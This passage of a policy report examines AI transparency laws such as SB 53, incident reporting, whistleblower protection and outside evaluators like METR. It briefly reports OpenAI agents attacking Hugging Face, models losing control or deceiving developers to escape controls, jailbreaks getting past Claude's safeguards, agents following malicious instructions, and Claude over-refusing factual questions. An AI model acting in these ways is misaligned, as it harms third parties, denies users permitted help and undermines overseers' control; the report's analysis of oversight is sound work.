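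Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, many of which predate the laws, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Developers' explanations failed to make 64 per cent of the material changes clear. The figure falls to 30 per cent if an explanation is counted as adequate when it at least mentions the kind of commitment involved. Three-quarters of all the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one. AI models did much of the coding, no second person coded the texts independently, and commitments that became stricter in one way and looser in another were counted as weaker. But the finding still points to a weakness in SB 53. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, and the law requires it only to justify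 the revision, not to list what changed.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching it. The nonprofit, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute resembles the earlier one over Google's Seoul promise, but the attorney general can now take such a case to court. There has been no public sign of a fine under SB 53. The AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

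The incident rules have done less than their supporters hoped. In 2026, companies disclosed dozens of cases in which they lost control of a model, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, later said it was unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold.

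The law may not have covered the attack because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term requires a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The last category is a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage could qualify only under this last category, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. A bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and make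 companies report losses of control.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports the emergency office has received. Its first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is due from January 2027.

There is little evidence on whether the laws have made companies more open. The Stanford index fell in December 2025, after the European duties began but before SB 53 took effect, and the researchers had changed the questions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* searches Hugging Face, where many developers share models, for their reactions to the European rules. But a developer can mention a law without disclosing anything more. A better test would score the same companies before and after a law takes effect, and compare items that the law requires with items it does not. Even then there would be few companies to study, and several laws began at nearly the same time.

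*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later rules. It calls for California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. It adds that the state must still settle basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to prioritize. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so the group knows the subject well but is not entirely disinterested.

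### What share-sale filings brought out

Securities law has produced some of the most specific disclosures about AI development. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a document describing its business and the main risks to it. If the filing contains a material falsehood or omission, investors who lose money can sue. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and the price fell by 10 per cent when such an omission came to light, it could owe investors close to $1 billion, about a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

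Anthropic filed for a share sale in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in September that the company had warned in the filing of existential risks to humanity from AI. In an amended version dated 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

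Securities law may not fully explain the disclosure. METR had published its assessment of the speed-up five days earlier, and had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic would have found it hard to say nothing, whatever it was filing. The filing does show that a company will tell investors things it might otherwise keep private. Anthropic has described compute information as commercially sensitive, yet Fortune found about $895 billion of future spending commitments in the filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

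A study of mining suggests that showing investors safety records can change how companies behave. From 2010, publicly traded American mine owners had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already find the records on a government website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with other companies' in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while output per worker fell by about 1 per cent. Investors and managers evidently paid more attention to the records once they appeared in the financial reports.

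Only companies that want public investors have to make share-sale filings, and the filings need to include only facts that matter to those investors. A company might therefore not have to disclose a danger that would fall mainly on other people. SB 53 focuses instead on harm to those other people, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### Objections to disclosure laws

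Some critics worry that companies will comply only superficially. A developer can write a vague framework, follow it faithfully and summarise a weak test in a compliant report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of letting companies choose their methods, but it does not excuse vague reporting. Zhu's proposal to make companies list each change to their commitments fits either view. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main safety policy, and the one Zhu checked in full showed every material change.

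Newsom's administration has moved towards ARI's position. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for state baseline standards, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who testified at an October hearing on SB 53, told CalMatters that the law "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

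The cost of paperwork is a weaker objection to SB 53, which mainly affects companies with revenue above $500 million and accepts the model documentation that many of them already publish, if it contains the required facts. Cost matters more when a law reaches small companies. In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005), Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz studied a later extension of American reporting rules to very small over-the-counter companies. Many left the regulated market to avoid the expense, although companies that were already reporting gained. AI developers can leave a market too. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) reports that developers have sometimes released models late there or not at all. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so European disclosure rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

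The risk that secrets will leak is harder to address. California limits it by exempting incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests and restricting staff access to the summaries. But the emergency office may share incident reports with the legislature, other agencies or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security, and each added recipient makes a leak more likely. Redaction protects companies better but weakens the disclosure, since the company decides first what counts as a trade secret. The company must keep the unredacted original for five years, so the attorney general could seek the missing text in a lawsuit.

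Companies also object that each of the fifty states could write different rules. So far the three state laws are similar, which keeps the extra work modest, but the new California bills could change that. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting the emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, as long as the federal rule is at least about as strict.

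### The draft federal law and California's SB 27

A federal law could replace the state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. A newer bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, would create federal rules and, for three years, override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it is still a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced.

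A single set of federal rules would be simpler for companies and would cover developers in every state. But Congress might override the state laws and impose weaker duties. ARI's complaint about SB 53 is relevant here even to people who like the law, because California can amend it every year, while Congress might leave an outdated national version in place for much longer. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid the problem, though it would allow some variation between states.

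A California bill would go further. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The emergency office could limit the compute that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay a developer's use of a new model to automate AI research.

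Mowshowitz (2026) reads through the bill's text in *RTFB* and supports the bill as a way to slow the race, but admits that a year earlier he would have feared clumsy or excessive enforcement. He reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes parts of the bill but worries about limits set as a fraction of a company's compute.

That worry is reasonable. Suppose a developer may use half of its compute for research. If it doubles its total from 100 units to 200, it can double its research from 50 units to 100 while reporting the same share. Rivals who saw only the percentages would think that nothing had changed. To know whether the developer had kept to a slower pace, they would also need the total, but Google refused to disclose its compute to the Stanford index for fear of helping competitors. A verifier could check the total without publishing it, but then rivals would have to trust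 the verifier.

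## Confidential reports and protection for insiders

When a developer reports a mistake to one trusted recipient instead of the public, rivals do not hear about it, which lowers R, and neither do journalists or most potential plaintiffs, which lowers E. In Ding's model, a confidential channel greatly reduced pursuit, but only on the assumption that it never leaks. People will use a real channel only if they trust it not to leak. American aviation has the longest record of earning that trust.

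### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, that crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

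The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in April 1975. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, pilots and air traffic controllers distrusted it because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near-collisions, and because the FAA could suspend the licence of anyone who admitted an error. The FAA had promised immunity in a near-miss scheme that began in 1968, but withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

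The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA studied human error and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties under its own programme, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the increase. But the main pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the scheme at that time, and it is hard to separate the effect of their support from that of the change of recipient.

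### How the scheme protects people who report

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or accident and, if so, passes it to the authorities with the name attached. For other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

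The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish a violation. If it discovers the violation some other way, it can put the violation on record but will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
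- the person reported to NASA within ten days.

Under the original immunity rule, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. The FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the rule had stopped another 116. One airline was also giving pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a regulation. Congressman John Burton replied that 28 per cent of the stopped cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Under the eventual compromise, only the person who files a report gets immunity.

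People kept reporting after the change. NASA had processed 500,000 reports by 2001, and its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million. Pilots are evidently willing to report with only limited immunity if they trust the recipient.

Some reports led directly to corrections. On a dark night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of this kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. At Tucson, a controller directed a pilot at 3,500 feet towards a mountain 3,699 feet high, and NASA's alert again led to a correction. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

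NASA says the number of accidents the scheme has prevented is unknowable, and aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports about runways could mean that runways had become more dangerous or that pilots had become more willing to report. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) adds that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of minor incidents predict changes in fatal accidents. The case for ASRS therefore rests on the particular hazards it uncovered. In 1979 the FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from it, which is hard to reconcile with the cases of Las Vegas and Tucson.

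### Early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential reporting system for AI. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells those able to fix it before telling the public. A dual-use capability, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software, could do serious harm but may also have good uses. "Finders", including developers and independent researchers, would send evidence of such a capability to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. In one scenario, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and developers use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

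O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the definition of a reportable capability is vague, cautious companies may flood the coordinator with reports to avoid liability, while others may stay silent because they are unsure whether legal protections cover them.

They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the channels built since then are more piecemeal. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same sequence as the hacking scenario, but Anthropic itself chose which defenders to include. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement lets members use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, but gives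 no figures that would let outsiders judge how much. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

The US government has concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the task force does not include CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and that experts expect this to hamper its work with infrastructure operators. The US effort is also narrower than the single coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, which would have handled biological weapons and models that evade human control as well.

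### Who could play NASA's part

The closest American match may be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has technical expertise and no power to fine AI companies. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips, so a developer might fear that admitting a problem would count against it in the department's other decisions. California's emergency office already receives incident reports, but it can pass them on, and SB 53 offers no immunity in return for reporting. The Frontier Model Forum has its members' trust, but competitors run it, and they may suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a disadvantage. NASA identified the same weakness in reporting schemes run by single airlines.

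Two other features of ASRS would be hard to copy. NASA does not let its analysts have continuing jobs with the FAA or airlines, whereas AI safety specialists often move between developers, evaluators and government. Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but so few companies train frontier models that the details of an unusual incident could identify the company. The organization receiving the reports might have to publish only the general lesson, or wait until the details were no longer sensitive.

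Immunity from penalties would be worth much less to a developer than to a pilot, who cannot work with a suspended licence. Waiving SB 53's fine could save a developer at most $1 million per violation. Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more. If plaintiffs could obtain the report of the invented developer that tells only a regulator, E would rise from 15 to 30. The developer's costs would then be 40 and its benefits still 35, so it would stay silent. A rule keeping the report out of court would bring the costs back to 25, and the developer would report.

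A 2015 federal law already shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Broad immunity could leave victims without compensation. One possible compromise is to follow the aviation rules, which exclude accidents and let the FAA record violations it discovers independently. An AI version could protect reports of near misses, such as an agent that escaped a test environment but did no damage, and leave cases of actual harm to the courts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also favours voluntary channels for near misses, and argues that companies will share less if sharing can create a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would also benefit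 from narrow reporting duties.

### Employees as a source

ASRS accepts reports from individual pilots as well as from airlines, so no airline controls what NASA learns. A major fear for pilots is punishment by the FAA, which can promise not to punish them. AI engineers have more to fear from their employers than from a regulator, so protecting them means restricting how their employers can retaliate.

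Employees can greatly raise the chance of discovery, which is part of P. Suppose twenty people know about a hidden test result and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 2.5 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 40 per cent. In the invented case at the start of this report, that increase is enough to make the developer publish. A company could respond by telling fewer people, but then fewer people could notice a mistake.

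SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. These rules matter because, as Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), OpenAI had made departing staff agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story. SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and to tell them each month what has happened to their report.

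The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a danger is not covered, and neither are contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill included. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A general California law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but many AI dangers involve no lawbreaking.

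The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect reports of security lapses and of substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive those rights, but the bill offers no reward for reporting.

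### Whether protection and rewards bring out true reports

Legal protection can be weak in practice. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, but Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that only 3.6 per cent of those who complained of retaliation in the first three years won at the initial stage. Reducing the financial cost of losing a job may help more. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more safety complaints to the federal regulator when their state raised unemployment benefits.

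The evidence for rewards is stronger. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and much of that fraud is in health care. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged corporate frauds. Employees had exposed 41 per cent of those in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere, and the rewards did not seem to produce more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, studied court rulings that changed the financial incentive to bring such lawsuits. When the incentive was stronger, people filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that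 the additional claims had substance.

Rewards can also discourage people who would have reported misconduct out of conscience. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), a survey experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, found signs that rewards could be counterproductive when people already considered the misconduct seriously wrong. Many AI safety researchers probably feel that way about creating catastrophic risk. A reward based on fines would also be small. The US securities regulator pays at most 30 per cent, and at that rate SB 53's maximum fine would yield $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher would lose by being dismissed. Protecting insiders' pay and covering their legal costs may therefore matter more than offering a reward.

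### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

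The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

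OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or the rule was a pretext. A company needs to control access to its secrets, even when it works with an evaluator. But even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more guarded, especially if they do not know what they are allowed to share.

The three wrote that they feared communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Nobody has published a survey or count of internal complaints showing whether this happened. If it did, the effect could be large, because one widely known dismissal can deter all employees at once. In the example of twenty employees, cutting each person's chance of reporting from 2.5 back to 0.5 per cent would lower the chance of discovery from 40 to 10 per cent.

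Whistleblower law probably would not protect the conduct OpenAI alleges. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company. The Grassley bill covers internal reports and reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. Neither lists outside evaluators. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved therefore takes a personal risk, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

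## Outside evaluators and auditors with inside access

An outside evaluator can examine a developer's private evidence and publish only a conclusion. If readers trust the evaluator, this raises B, the benefit of being believed, without adding much to R, the loss to rivals.

How much an evaluator raises B depends on how often it would approve a false claim. Consider the invented developer from the start of this report, whose models have sped up its research. The public thinks the claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and full belief would be worth $40 million to the developer. Suppose an evaluator confirms every true claim and a fraction f of false ones. After a confirmation, the claim is true with probability 1/(1 + f), so B is 40/(1 + f) million dollars. Suppose also that publishing only the conclusion cuts R from $40 million to $25 million. B then exceeds R if f is below 60 per cent,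 so the developer gains by inviting the evaluator in. If the evaluator approves everything, B stays at $20 million and the developer keeps quiet.

A company that chooses, pays or can silence its evaluator is likely to raise f. Four economists measured how large this effect can be among pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for the new rules and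 left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, the fee varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'.

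Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from a network of economists who run such trials, reports that auditors put 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent really were. If the 7 per cent were all genuine violators, auditors passed 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit. A plant with a clean report then had a 44 per cent chance of complying, against 41 per cent for plants in general, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the report. An AI evaluator with an f of 88 per cent would raise B only from 20 to about 21.

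The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules, not from better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because truthful audits changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but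 in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when payment for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

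### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore depended on records and explanations that Anthropic supplied.

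Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the scores gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

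This differed mainly in emphasis from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the speed-up below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold.

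METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR says it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It listed these gaps in a table, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they must still rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

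Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help rivals. His reason is plausible for progress in algorithms, since a rival could save months by learning which lines of research had paid off. But Anthropic made the final decision on every redaction. McCandlish's reason would be easier to believe if a referee could read the full text and overrule unnecessary redactions.

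Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. California's SB 27 would require a similar check.

Few of Gujarat's reforms have reached AI auditing:

| Gujarat's new rules | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the auditor at random | Anthropic and METR agreed to work together |
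| A central pool paid a fixed fee | METR took no money from Anthropic, but used free tokens |
| Colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings | No second evaluator routinely repeated the work |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No equivalent |
| Reports went to a regulator that could impose penalties | METR published its report after Anthropic's redactions |

AI auditing has made the most progress on evaluators' financial independence from the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

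### Government institutes and rival companies as testers

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither relies on AI companies for its budget. Both have tested models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so companies can refuse testing.

The British institute's stated policy in 2024 was to publish selected results and withhold proprietary or sensitive details. Its first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour, which gave companies little reason to improve. That November, the British and American institutes published a joint report that named the model they tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team usually got past the model's built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks.

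Other findings reach the public only through the company. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and later described them publicly, so it could report the problem and its solution together. Outsiders cannot tell how many other findings remain private.

Testers can examine a model without permission if its weights are public. In September 2025 the American centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek, reporting that agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. The result may be right, but a Chinese developer has little reason to regard an American agency as neutral.

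Rival companies can also test each other. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, after relaxing some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests, and then published their findings. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 was at least as well behaved overall. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

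Each company therefore published some results that favoured its rival. That is encouraging, but each also had a reason to be gentle, because the other was about to publish too. The exchange revealed nothing about unreleased models or internal research, where rivals have most to hide. It did survive a dispute that same summer, when Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

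### Levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish "limited assurance," which means that modest checks found nothing wrong, from "reasonable assurance," a positive opinion based on much deeper testing. Without a similar distinction for AI, a company could use the term "independent audit" for both a week spent questioning its model and a year spent inside its offices.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

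METR's work has been well short of the top level. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR said afterwards that its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

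Readers could learn from an audit's level how hard the auditor had looked, which would help them estimate f, but not whether the system was safe. A company could also choose a high level for a narrow question and leave its internal models out of the audit. The audit's scope therefore needs to appear beside its level.

### California's AB 1

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. The state's main attempt is AB 1, announced in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill was introduced on 7 December, co-sponsored by the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI, and would amend SB 53 to place outside evaluators inside major AI companies. It would also cover more companies and extend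 the rules to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would lower the compute threshold to the European level of 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it but expects its drafters to fix technical problems. Some OpenAI employees also support it, and California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Newsweek warns that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the state's proposed testing requirements.

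The biggest change would be to require developers by law to give evaluators inside access. At present, Anthropic decides whether METR keeps its access. But a legal requirement would not guarantee truthful reports, since Gujarat's old audits were compulsory and still produced false ones. The law would also have to settle who picks the evaluator, who pays for the work, who repeats it as a check, and whether the company or the state has the final say on redactions.

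Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks, but those supervisors have a mixed record. In 2012 American regulators had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from them. On-site examiners help only if they can demand the right records and punish a company for hiding them.

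Public officials can also be lenient. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that the federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as the state ones did, and that concern for the local economy partly explained the states' leniency. California could face the same temptation with its AI industry, although so far it has regulated AI more strictly than the federal government.

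### Security, capture and too few people

One security objection to inside access is that every evaluator gives attackers another way to reach a company's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

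Keeping the evidence on the company's own machines reduces this risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's embedded staff use Anthropic's equipment and offices. But a company that controls the equipment could watch what its evaluators look at and prepare for their next question, unlike a factory facing an unannounced visit.

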